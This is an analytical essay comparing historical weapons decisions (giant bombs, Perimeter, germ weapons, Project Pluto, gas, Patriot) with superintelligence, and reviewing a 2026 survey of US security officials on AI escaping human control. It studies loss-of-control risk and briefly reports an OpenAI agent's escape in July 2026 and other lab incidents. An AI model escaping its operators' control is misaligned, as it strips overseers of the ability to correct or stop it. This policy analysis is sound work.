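In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll with a force of 15 megatons, much more than its designers expected. The fallout also surprised them and forced the evacuation of inhabited atolls downwind. Four months later Teller told the General Advisory Committee that his laboratory at Livermore was working on a 1,000-megaton device called Gnomon, which would set off a 10,000-megaton device called Sundial. Sundial would be about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. A study from 1963 suggested that a weapon of that size, exploding 28 miles up, could start fires across an area the size of France.

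The minutes, quoted in Wellerstein's *In Search of a Bigger Boom* (2012), record that one committee member was shocked by the idea because "it would contaminate the earth". Rabi, by then the chairman, dismissed it as an "advertising stunt". Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, thought the top end of the range of warheads was more or less complete. He saw little need for anything bigger if the country could routinely make 3-megaton warheads that were easy to deliver.

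Nobody built Sundial, but this is not a clear case of restraint. Livermore kept working on Gnomon for several years after the committee's shocked reaction and planned to test a prototype in 1956, though the test never happened. Most of Teller's testimony is still classified, so it is hard to say how much that reaction influenced the outcome.

The Soviet Union went further. In July 1961 the physicist Andrei Sakharov told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that more nuclear tests were unnecessary. Khrushchev snapped that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov, who then managed the construction of a 100-megaton bomb. Sakharov worried about long-term deaths from fallout, so he replaced some of the uranium with lead, which halved the yield and cut the fallout by much more. The bomb exploded over the Arctic that October at 50 megatons and is still the largest human-made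 explosion. Both superpowers looked into 100-megaton missile warheads, but neither went ahead with them.

Countries lost little by giving up very large bombs. The area a bomb destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a 100-megaton bomb destroys about 22 times as much ground as a 1-megaton bomb, while a hundred separate 1-megaton bombs destroy 100 times as much. Even a general who wanted to do as much damage as possible would have preferred the smaller bombs.

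In a 1960 book, partly reprinted by Air Force Magazine as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), the RAND nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. It would cost perhaps $10 billion, and a computer would set it off automatically if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable, according to a list quoted by the Hudson Institute. Apart from possible coding errors, the machine would be close to ideal for deterring a direct attack.

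Kahn still rejected the machine because it was "not sufficiently controllable". If deterrence failed even once, it would kill everyone and no human could intervene. He didn't think a manual trigger would solve the problem, since no government would spend billions to give a few individuals that much power over the whole world. He also expected the Soviets to rush to build their own. He had once hesitated to discuss the idea in case "some colonel" wrote an official requirement for it, but found that practically everybody he spoke to considered it unacceptable.

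Kahn thought that most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or even surrender, than buy a doomsday machine. His view is the best support for Tegmark in the nuclear literature, and it contradicts the Lowy Institute's prediction that states will choose probable catastrophe over certain defeat.

This support comes from a thought experiment, however, and control was only one of Kahn's reasons. Moral and political objections aside, he said the main reason was that both superpowers were content with the status quo. The United States already had a great deal, and the Soviet Union expected to gain much more without running excessive risks. A government that expects to fall permanently behind in AI is not in that position. The doomsday machine also would have had no use except deterrence. Superintelligence could bring new medicines, economic growth and better weapons,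 and its owner might enjoy some of these for years before anything went wrong.

### Locks, delegated authority and Perimeter

Commanders want a nuclear weapon to go off whenever the proper authority orders it to, and never otherwise. These aims conflict, because a lock that stops a rogue officer may also stop a legitimate launch if the code fails to arrive.

RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* suggested "extensive use of locking devices" to reduce the chance of an accident as nuclear weapons became more numerous and scattered. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such devices for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those that American troops held. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* describes the order and the paper behind it, by Kennedy's science adviser Jerome Wiesner, who wanted to guard against unauthorised use, including by an "individual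 psychotic".

Many officers disliked the locks. They worried that the locks would fail in battle, and some took them as an insult to their troops. The Navy's missile submarines had no comparable locks until the 1990s. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the Air Force had set the launch codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid slowing the crews down. The Air Force denies this. Even without that story, the officers' resistance complicates the claim that armed forces insist on control. They wanted to control the weapons themselves, and a civilian president had to impose a safeguard that might have got in their way.

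Presidents also gave up some control over nuclear weapons. In the mid-1950s, Dwight Eisenhower began authorising commanders to use them without asking him first, initially for air defence, according to documents edited by Burr (2001). Instructions from 1959 covered the case where a nuclear strike had cut the president off from senior defence officials. Kennedy and Johnson seem to have kept the arrangement, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. The National Security Archive, a research group that obtains secret government documents, concludes that presidents accepted "almost automatic" use against incoming bombers but otherwise tried to prevent impulsive use.

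The Soviet Union also feared that a first strike would kill its leaders before they could respond, so it built Perimeter, which went into service in 1985. Leaders would switch the system on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the links to the General Staff failed, authority would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting firing orders to the surviving missiles. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter, said that its designers had considered and rejected a version with no people in the bunker.

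Perimeter was close to what Kahn called a "homicide pact", in which failed deterrence automatically destroys both sides. It differed from his doomsday machine because it was meant to strike the United States, not the whole planet. Kahn thought policy-makers preferred a homicide pact to a doomsday machine because at least the enemy would be the one killing them. Perimeter also had a sensible purpose, because leaders who knew that retaliation was certain could wait to see whether an alarm was real.

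Both governments therefore kept a person in the launch process, but moved that person further down the chain of command because they feared what the other side could do in half an hour. They accepted a somewhat higher risk of an unauthorised or mistaken launch in return for a better guarantee of retaliation. Each step had a good military reason, and nobody in Washington or Moscow decided to have an uncontrollable arsenal. This is a closer parallel to how AI might erode control than any of the arguments about giant bombs.

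### Forty years without a nuclear war

In his two-races analogy, Tegmark treats the Cold War as a race for dominance that never became a suicide race. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, but the world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads by 1986, far more than either side needed to make an attack on it suicidal.

The peace was also partly luck. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single switch had kept one of them from exploding. During the Cuban missile crisis the captain of a Soviet submarine, harassed by American ships, reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 Soviet satellites signaled that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly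 guessed it was a false alarm.

Forty years without a nuclear war does not by itself show whether the superpowers ran a small risk or a very large one. If the chance of war had been 1% a year, the world would have had about a 67% chance of avoiding one for all forty years. At 3% a year, it would still have had about a 30% chance.

A bigger problem with the analogy is when the fatal step comes. During the Cold War, governments could build nuclear weapons and still choose not to launch them. Tegmark believes that with superintelligence the fatal step is building it, or at least switching it on. The nuclear powers almost never held back from building a weapon they thought would be useful. Their restraint came later, and governments might not have that chance if a superintelligence escaped. The nuclear powers also knew fairly well what a launch would do, whereas a government approving the next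 AI model wouldn't know whether it could control that model.

A weapon's usefulness predicts the nuclear decisions better than its danger does. Sundial and the 100-megaton missile would have added little to what the superpowers already had, and the doomsday machine had no use beyond deterrence. The hydrogen bomb frightened its inventors, but it looked valuable, and Truman's advisers feared a Soviet monopoly more. In these cases, lack of control never led officials to turn down a weapon they expected to give them a large advantage.

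Even the largest hydrogen bomb had no aims of its own, so we can't tell from the nuclear record what Truman would have done about a weapon that might turn on him. His advisers would probably still have asked first what the weapon would add and what would happen if the Soviets got it first. Superintelligence looks much more like the hydrogen bomb than like Sundial on both questions, at least until someone can show a president that it would not obey.

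## When have armed forces given up weapons they could not control?

In November 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons, saying they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and could cause global epidemics. Few decisions by a major power come closer to what Tegmark predicts for superintelligence, so it matters how much Nixon's stated reason actually drove his decision.

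### The germs Nixon gave up

The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War, and President Nixon gave them up in 1969 even though they had worked in trials on animals. The arsenal included the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularaemia. Trials in the Pacific, with monkeys on barges as the targets, had shown that an aircraft could spread an infectious cloud over a very large area.

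In April 1969 Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, proposed the review that led to Nixon's decision, partly because he expected criticism of the chemical and biological programmes, according to the National Security Archive. Thousands of sheep had died near an Army testing ground in Utah the year before, apparently from nerve gas. The review started on 28 May and reached Nixon's advisers on 10 November. In their summary, the National Security Council staff admitted that the country had "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on either kind of weapon.

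Defence Secretary Laird wanted to end the offensive biological programme. The president's scientific advisers agreed and recommended destroying the stockpile. Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had opposed the hydrogen bomb twenty years earlier. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive capability as a deterrent. Nixon sided with Laird and the scientists. Scientific advisers had also opposed the Joint Chiefs in the hydrogen bomb debate, but the defence secretary at that time supported the Chiefs, and the scientists lost.

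Opponents of germ weapons won partly because the weapons were awkward to use. Germs take days to make anyone ill, and sunlight or a change in the weather can ruin an attack, so a commander could not plan a battle around them. Nixon also had nuclear weapons. His speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who lobbied the administration, argued that germs could give poor countries a cheap way to kill on a vast scale. The United States was rich and already had a nuclear arsenal, so it had little to gain from showing them how to do it.

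Nixon's warning about global epidemics did not fit his own biological arsenal well. American weapons designers had mostly chosen diseases that do not pass easily from person to person, so that an attack would stay roughly where it was aimed. They could not be sure how a real population would respond, so Nixon was right to call the effects unpredictable. But his other choices that day suggest that unpredictability alone was not enough to make him give up a weapon. He kept lethal chemical weapons for retaliation because the Soviet Union had plenty of them, even though gas drifts too. He also kept the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam.

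Uncontrollability was probably a sincere reason, and a good one to give in public, but Nixon never had to weigh it against a weapon he badly wanted.

Nixon extended his ban on biological weapons to toxins in February 1970, but the CIA did not fully obey. Its staff kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, in a laboratory until officials discovered it in 1975.

### Moscow signs the treaty and builds more

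Nixon's decision opened the way to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. The convention has no inspection system, which the United States could accept because it had already decided it was better off without the weapons, whatever other countries did.

Soviet leaders signed the treaty and then secretly expanded their own programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories set up in the early 1970s that posed as a civilian drug business. Ken Alibek, its deputy head, who moved to the United States in 1992, said it employed more than 30,000 people at its peak, with tens of thousands more in other parts of the programme. He had run a plant in Kazakhstan that could, in wartime, make 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year. The Soviet military also stockpiled smallpox and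 plague, which, unlike anthrax, spread from person to person. It intended them for distant targets, assuming that an epidemic in America would not reach Russia.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Afterwards they built a bigger plant in Kazakhstan, moved production there and increased it. This is about as direct a test of the "danger to the builder" argument as history offers, and the argument failed it, because the state expanded production of a weapon that had killed its own citizens.

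Part of the explanation is that Soviet officials did not believe Nixon. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues thought the American renunciation was a lie and that their programme was catching up with a hidden American one. Outsiders also could not easily find out what the Soviets were doing. Meselson himself at first thought the meat story plausible. He did not lead a team to Sverdlovsk until 1992, when it mapped the victims along a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme in 1989, 17 years after the treaty was signed, when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of the programme's directors, defected to Britain.

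### A missile that would have poisoned its allies

Project Pluto is the clearest American example of a military turning down a machine it had shown could work. In 1957 the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission began developing a cruise missile powered by a nuclear reactor, which would heat incoming air and blast it out of the back. According to *The flying crowbar*, a history of the project, the missile would have flown into enemy territory at treetop height and dropped several nuclear bombs on separate targets.

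In May 1964 engineers in Nevada ran the reactor at full power for five minutes, producing 513 megawatts. On 1 July the government cancelled the project, after spending $260 million. The Nevada National Security Sites (2023) history reports that some in the military had begun to worry about America's allies, since the missile would have deafened, flattened and irradiated the people beneath it on its way to the Soviet Union. Planners also struggled to find anywhere to test it in flight, because a missile that could stay up almost indefinitely might stray towards a city.

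But most of this was predictable in 1957, and the project still ran for seven years. By 1964, though, the United States had ballistic missiles, which reached their targets much faster and which no defence of the time could stop, as Chapman University's *Project Pluto* explains. It also says that officials considered Pluto too provocative. The danger gave them a good reason to cancel the missile once they no longer needed it.

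Russia later took up the same idea. In 2018 it announced Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as one of several weapons meant to get past American defences, according to Scientific American's *Here's How a Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Works* (2025). A reactor, probably from this programme, came down in water in 2019. It went critical while a crew was recovering it, and seven people died, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *A possible design for Burevestnik* (2026).

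Russia kept testing the Burevestnik missile. Its top general reported that one flew 14,000 km in about 15 hours on 21 October 2025. Norwegian military intelligence confirmed the flight but not every detail of the Russian account, and Lawyers, Guns & Money cautions that there is little public evidence. *What We Know About Russia's Latest Test* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports that President Putin ordered preparations to put the missile into service. In August 2026, monitoring ships and radiation-detecting aircraft again gathered around the Arctic launch site (Nilsen, *Russia readies for Burevestnik test season*, 2026). By early December, there was no public report of another flight.

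Jake Hecla and R. Scott Kemp of MIT worked out a likely design for Russia's nuclear-powered Skyfall missile by comparing its size with objects in Russian factory videos, such as a desk and a fire extinguisher. They concluded that the missile almost certainly blows outside air straight through the nuclear fuel, which would leave a trail of radiation. Hecla said in NPR's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026) that people near the test site could be at "enormous risk".

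Burevestnik is a difficult case for Tegmark's argument because it seems to add little military value. CSIS's *Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile* points out that Russia can already hit the United States with a large part of its nuclear forces, "with or without these novel delivery systems". So Moscow has a substitute, as Washington did in 1964. The difference is that Russian leaders worry that American defences will one day stop their ordinary missiles, and perhaps also that they enjoy having a weapon nobody else has. The previous section showed that usefulness predicts most decisions about nuclear weapons, but it does not predict this one very well, since officials who fear what a rival might build can come to see a nearly useless weapon as necessary.

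### Gas, the wind and the enemy's gas

Armies could not control poison gas once they had released it. The German army waited days for the right wind before it opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine near Ypres in April 1915. The wind in Flanders usually comes from the west, so it tended to blow towards the Germans.

The British also released gas from cylinders at Loos in September. The air was almost still along part of the line, and one officer in charge of the cylinders did not want to open them, but his divisional commander ordered him to go ahead whatever the conditions. The gas lingered or drifted back, injuring more than 2,000 British soldiers, few of whom died.

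Both sides in the First World War kept using gas after finding that they couldn't control it. They put it into artillery shells, which released it over the enemy's trenches, so the wind mattered less. They also handed out better masks and invented worse gases. By the end of the war, gas had killed around 90,000 soldiers and injured about a million more. This case is evidence against the hope that loss of control will put generals off, because the generals treated it as an engineering problem and mostly solved it.

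In the Second World War, the armies fighting in Europe had far more powerful gases than in the First and did not use them on the battlefield. A 1925 treaty prohibited chemical warfare, but several countries had reserved the right to retaliate, and all the main powers kept stocks. Morality cannot explain Germany's restraint, since its government was murdering millions of people, many of them with gas.

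Fear of retaliation explains much more. Germany had thousands of tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent the Allies didn't have and had no real defence against. In 1943 Otto Ambros, a chemist who helped run its production, told Hitler that the Allies probably had it too. Ambros was wrong, but Hitler held back from using it. In July 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting London, Churchill asked his military planners to study drenching German cities with gas. They advised that it wouldn't be decisive, would slow the Allied armies in France, and would lead Germany to gas British cities. Churchill complained that he could not overcome "the parsons and the warriors" at once, and dropped the idea.

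Armed forces also had practical objections to gas. It suits a static front better than a fast-moving one, because an attacker has to advance through it. It is also dangerous to store. In December 1943, German bombers hit an American ship carrying mustard gas in the Italian port of Bari, and the leak injured hundreds of people.

This case offers some hope for AI, because for nearly six years two enemies who did not trust each other kept a tacit bargain not to use gas. But the bargain covered only use. Each side kept its own gas as insurance, and each could see at once if the other broke the deal. Neither condition helps much if, as Tegmark believes, building superintelligence is itself the fatal step. Japan, meanwhile, used gas repeatedly in China, which could not retaliate in kind.

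### The Patriot after 2003

Patriot, an American air defence system, works the most like AI of these cases. Its computer tracks objects in the sky, classifies them as aircraft or missiles, and in automatic mode can fire at them unless a person intervenes. An incoming ballistic missile leaves the crew very little time, so the Army wanted the computer to do most of these tasks.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery lacked its usual link to other units, which might have corrected the mistake. The crew had about a minute to decide. They had learned to trust the system, so they fired, killing both airmen.

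Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that a person would have to make them ready before anything could fire. Paul Scharre describes how this safeguard failed. On 2 April a battery detected what looked like a ballistic missile heading towards it. The officer in charge ordered the launchers made ready, meaning to decide about firing afterwards, but the system was still in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptors hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

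In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged that Patriot had nevertheless done well, because it had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties while about 60 batteries were deployed, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone eventually. The board wanted better ways of identifying aircraft, better links between batteries, and more human oversight of the system's major actions.

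The Army worked on the first two and tightened the rules for engaging aircraft, but it kept the Patriot, including its automatic mode. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, argued more than a decade later that the Army still had not given crews the training they needed to supervise the system. He thought that a person who watches a system make thousands of correct decisions is poorly prepared to catch a wrong one.

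Accepting these accidents was reasonable, because without the Patriot, Iraqi missiles might have killed many more people than the system killed by mistake, and engineers could find the causes of its errors. But the same reasoning would apply to more capable AI, whose early failures would probably also be small, explainable and outweighed by its benefits. A military that had learned from the Patriot would expect to be able to fix the next system too.

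### Do lists of abandoned technologies help?

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that governments and scientists have held back from promising technologies surprisingly often, even when many people thought development was inevitable. He has collected about 160 possible examples. Katja Grace, a founder of the research group AI Impacts, made a similar case in 2022, citing technologies such as human reproductive cloning, which scientists could probably have pursued much further. She also argued that people overestimate the incentive to race to build a machine that is likely to kill its makers.

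Pluto is enough to refute "someone will always build it" as a general law. But a list of technologies that people gave up can't show how often people give up dangerous ones, because it leaves out the ones they built. To measure that, someone would have to list every weapon that experts had warned was uncontrollable and count how many governments went ahead. The count would include the Soviet germ factories, Burevestnik and the hydrogen bomb.

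Many supposed cases of restraint may also have had nothing to do with caution. A technology can fail because it costs too much or because something else works better, and in hindsight the failure will look like a wise choice. Maas admits that many of his candidate cases need much more analysis.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because officials who reject an idea early leave few records, and those records may stay secret for decades. Defence ministries could have rejected dozens of ideas without Maas or any other researcher hearing of it.

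Comparing cases that ended differently can avoid some of these problems. The table scores the weapons above on four conditions that might lead a government to give one up. "Confidence about rivals" means that leaders thought an enemy would gain little from their restraint, either because the enemy would hold back too or because its weapon wouldn't matter.

| Case | Low military value? | Substitute at hand? | Danger to the user? | Confidence about rivals? | Outcome |
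|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US germ weapons, 1969 | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Gave them up |
| Soviet germ weapons after 1972 | No, in Moscow's view | Yes | Yes | No | Expanded |
| Project Pluto, 1964 | Yes, by then | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cancelled |
| Burevestnik | Yes, in most outsiders' view | Yes | Yes | No | Still in development |
| Gas, First World War | No | No | Yes | No | Used and improved |
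| Gas in Europe, Second World War | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, through fear of retaliation | Stockpiled, not used in battle |
| Patriot, 2003 | No | No | Yes | No | Modified and kept |
| Superintelligence | No | Only if tool AI is nearly as good | Yes, but experts disagree | No | Undecided |

Every weapon in the table endangered its own side to some degree, so danger alone cannot explain why governments gave up some and kept others. The outcomes fit best with how confident each government was about its rivals. However, there are only seven cases, and it is easy to read confidence into a government's decision once you know it held back.

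Superintelligence clearly meets only the condition about danger, and even that depends on whom officials believe. Governments expect it to be enormously valuable. Tool AI might substitute for it, but nobody knows how far short it would fall. American officials have no confidence that China would hold back, or that a Chinese superintelligence wouldn't matter.

The best reply on Tegmark's behalf is that the leaders who approved these weapons were never in much danger from them. Chlorine blew back on privates, and the spores at Sverdlovsk killed people who lived or worked downwind. A superintelligence that took control of a country would remove its president and generals along with everyone else, so leaders should take that danger far more seriously than they took a leak in a provincial city. None of the seven cases shows how leaders behave when a weapon threatens them personally, and such a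 threat could change their behavior only if they believed in it.

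## What do national security professionals say about losing control of AI?

Many people who work in American national security believe that AI could escape human control. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 current and former officials, military officers and outside experts for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years.

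That is good evidence for the first prediction, that security institutions would see such a system as a threat, but weak evidence for the other three.

### Who answered

The institute sent out 350 invitations and collected answers from 30 April to 15 July 2026. The survey had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes, and anyone who finished it could claim $150. Of the 111 people who finished, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Nearly half of that group had served in the Defense Department and about a fifth in an intelligence agency. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council.

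The institute used a convenience sample, recruiting people through professional networks and then asking them to suggest others. About 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. An infantry colonel or an analyst who covers Iran was much less likely to be invited, and people who worry about AI are probably more willing to spend most of an hour answering questions about it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people who see AI as an important policy issue.

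The bias matters a lot for claims about what "the national security community" thinks, but less for predicting what a president would hear, since the officials who follow AI would write the briefing.

The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads, supported the survey and was a partner in it. The foreword presents the survey as a search for a "Compton constant", Tegmark's term for the probability of losing control. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote the questions, with advice from the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in eliciting predictions. The funding therefore probably affected the survey's topics more than people's answers.

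All the respondents were based in the United States, so the survey isn't evidence of British opinion. It also doesn't separate the answers of current and former officials, though a researcher who worked on it said many respondents were still in government.

### A one-in-three chance of what?

Respondents disagreed widely about the risk of losing control. The middle half of their estimates ran from 15% to 75%, and the answers clustered towards the two ends instead of around the median. But 87% put the chance at 10% or more.

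The median respondent put the probability of AI escaping control within ten years at 33%, and so thought it twice as likely not to happen. The Institute for Security and Technology has twice misdescribed this result. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reports that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape control in that time, which confuses a median probability with a share of people. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that at the launch event the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, called respondents "very confident" that it would happen.

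It is also unclear exactly what respondents were estimating. The press release describes AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it", which is full loss of control. The survey report mentions only AI that "operates outside human control", and it doesn't include the questionnaire. If respondents were given the report's looser wording, some might have counted an incident like the OpenAI agent's escape in July 2026.

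The question about control covered only the ten years to 2036 and was not specifically about superintelligence. The median respondent expected AGI in 2032 and the step from AGI to superintelligence in 2038, while twenty people thought that step would never happen. Many of the people who gave a high figure therefore seem to expect trouble from systems weaker than superintelligence.

These officials expect to lose control of AI sooner than Tegmark's argument requires, which supports his case. But a government that acted on their worry might tighten the rules for ordinary AI agents without restricting superintelligence research.

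Some respondents worried about a slower loss of control, with 39% ranking humans gradually ceding agency to AI among the top three threats that AI poses to national security. One feared "not fully understanding what all has been outsourced to AI" and that human skills would waste away in the meantime. As the first section explained, a security agency has no obvious project to block if humans lose control this gradually.

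### Losing control without a catastrophe

Most respondents did not expect a loss of control to kill vast numbers of people. Only 26% saw a 10% or greater chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with more than 10 million deaths before 2050. A majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. Dean Ball's guess of 0.01% for an AI takeover would have fit among those answers.

Suppose someone sees a 33% chance of losing control of AI within ten years and a 4% chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people by 2050. Catastrophes that follow a loss of control can't be more likely than all catastrophes together, so to be consistent, this person must believe that a loss of control would have at most a 12% chance (4% divided by 33%) of causing one by 2050. Tegmark, by contrast, treats losing control of a superintelligence as the end of the state that built it. An official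 who expects to survive most losses of control has a reason to demand better containment and monitoring, but a much weaker reason to stop the research.

Even among the 26%, some may have been thinking about misuse rather than loss of control. Respondents most often named misuse by adversaries as a top threat, with 72% putting it in their top three, and the survey's examples of misuse were biological and cyber weapons made with AI's help. If terrorists started a pandemic with an AI model's advice, respondents could count it as an AI-caused catastrophe even though the model did what its users wanted.

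The small sample makes the figure even less certain, since it represents only about 29 people. The share among all 350 people invited would be 8% if none of those who did not respond would have given such a high estimate, and 77% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows how much the result depends on who chose to answer.

### How much risk is too much?

The survey also asked respondents for the highest risk of catastrophe worth accepting for the economic and strategic gains of leading in AI. About a third (35%) set the limit below 1%, while 26% set it at 5% or higher, including 12% who set it at 20% or higher. Almost a quarter felt too uncertain to name a limit.

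Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then compared each person's limit with that person's estimate of the risk. Of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions, about half of the total, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit. The press release led with this result. Twenty-five people put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine put both in the same range, and 22 put the risk in a lower range. The nine are ambiguous because the answers were ranges, so someone who thought the risk was 2% and the limit should be 4% could have ticked the same box for both.

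The firm result is that 25 people, fewer than a quarter of everyone surveyed, thought the country was taking more risk than AI leadership was worth. This is less dramatic than the press release, but still remarkable given their backgrounds. The question asked them to consider the strategic benefits, so they weren't simply overlooking competition with China.

This is the closest the survey comes to supporting Tegmark's prediction about how security officials would weigh the race. But it doesn't show what those 25 people would do about the risk. Someone who finds a risk unacceptable might want to halt development, or want a large safety research programme while development continues.

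### What would they rather build?

Respondents were asked in one question which kind of AI system developers should prioritise. The options were four combinations of purpose (narrow or general) and autonomy (how far a system acts on its own). For example, a program that looks for intruders in one network without supervision would be narrow but highly autonomous, while a chatbot that answers questions on any subject, but only when asked, would be general but not very autonomous.

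| | Narrow purpose | General purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Low autonomy** | 22% | 28% |
| **High autonomy** | 28% | 10% |

Only 10% of respondents would prioritise systems that are both general and highly autonomous, the kind that the leading companies are trying to build. Most respondents seem to share Tegmark's preference for tools. They apparently don't object to autonomy or generality alone, since many of them found each acceptable without the other.

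However, a respondent could want most of the money to go to narrow systems and still want the United States to build a general one before anybody else does. The answers on speed and safety suggest that many would hesitate to slow down: 38% wanted a balance between the two, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. The safety group was larger than the speed group by only about three people, though the foreword describes the preference as "already tilted toward caution". Strong support was more common for safety (12%) than for speed (2%).

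Respondents were much firmer about particular weapons. Almost all (96%) said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% opposed letting AI run nuclear command and control on its own. A smaller majority (56%) supported a red line against weapons that kill without a human's authorisation. These answers fit the earlier evidence about commanders, who insist on controlling the most dangerous weapons but will trade away some control over others.

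A majority (61%) also wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, while 10% were opposed. Such agreements could be a first step towards restraining a rival's superintelligence project, though an agreement about drones or missiles wouldn't cover a company's research model, which isn't a weapon. When respondents rated ways of reducing catastrophic risk, they had the least confidence in international coordination.

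None of the results in the report or its appendices concern halting superintelligence. The additional charts in the appendix cover cyber defence, nuclear command, biological weapons and the comparison of risks with limits. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss a public call to prohibit superintelligence, but they don't report how many respondents agree with it. The survey therefore doesn't show whether respondents would block a company or a foreign state from building it, and it would be wrong to infer that from their estimates of danger.

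Their written comments suggest they would disagree. Some stressed winning the competition, while others wanted to move resources into arms control even if that made American AI less capable. One complained that leaders had "focused too much on the risk" and so held back innovation. Another thought AGI and superintelligence were not "useful constructs to inform policy". Several suspected companies of defining the terms to attract investors.

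### Warning signs

Respondents split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system, with 39% confident that they would and 39% sceptical. Only 5% were very confident. This complicates any plan in which agencies wait for clear evidence before acting, because many of their own experts doubt that the evidence will come.

Someone would also need to act on a warning. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, respondents were "clear" that no institutional mechanism exists for doing so. But this claim is based on open-ended comments, and the detailed findings attribute the concern to a "smaller but insistent group". One respondent saw "little to no legal frameworks or guidelines for use". Another expected safety to remain a low priority because of domestic pressure to deregulate. Some well-placed people therefore know of no procedure, but the comments don't establish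 how many of the 111 respondents agree.

Others complained that the government could not test AI systems independently and had to rely on what companies told it (Geller 2026, *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs’ claims, experts say*).

The institute also put a question about recovery to the 42 respondents who took an optional cybersecurity section. If an AI system went beyond what it was meant to do in cyberspace, could its operators get it back under control? Nobody was highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, and 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible. About half said it would depend entirely on how the system was built and deployed. These respondents were mostly cybersecurity experts, but the report's opening discussion presents their answers as if they came from the whole sample.

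All of these people answered before the agent escaped at OpenAI and before Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed incidents of their own. Tkeshelashvili said she was sure the incidents would have influenced the results. The incidents probably would have raised the estimates of losing control, but their effect on the estimates of catastrophe is harder to guess, because people could take them either as a warning or as proof that escapes are survivable.

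### Former officials who want a prohibition

Some former security leaders have gone further than the survey's respondents and signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, a one-sentence statement that the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

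Fortune (2025) reported that the signatories included Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who held the top US military post, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, under Presidents Bush and Obama. Susan Rice, Obama's National Security Advisor, also signed. Both endorsed roughly what Tegmark predicts their successors will do.

It is hard to tell why the two signed, because the announcement quotes neither of them and lists unemployment and lost civil liberties among the dangers as well as loss of control. The signatories may also have disagreed about what they were signing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the best known, called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" and denied that it was a ban in the usual sense. The statement also leaves out who would enforce the prohibition and what the United States should do if China ignored it, and a serving official would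 have to advise on both.

Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on arms control for Obama's National Security Council, wrote that until developers know that the technology cannot escape human control, "it must not be unleashed". This puts the burden of proof on developers, as the Food and Drug Administration did with thalidomide. Mark Beall, who worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, argued that when researchers warn of extinction, "prudence demands we listen".

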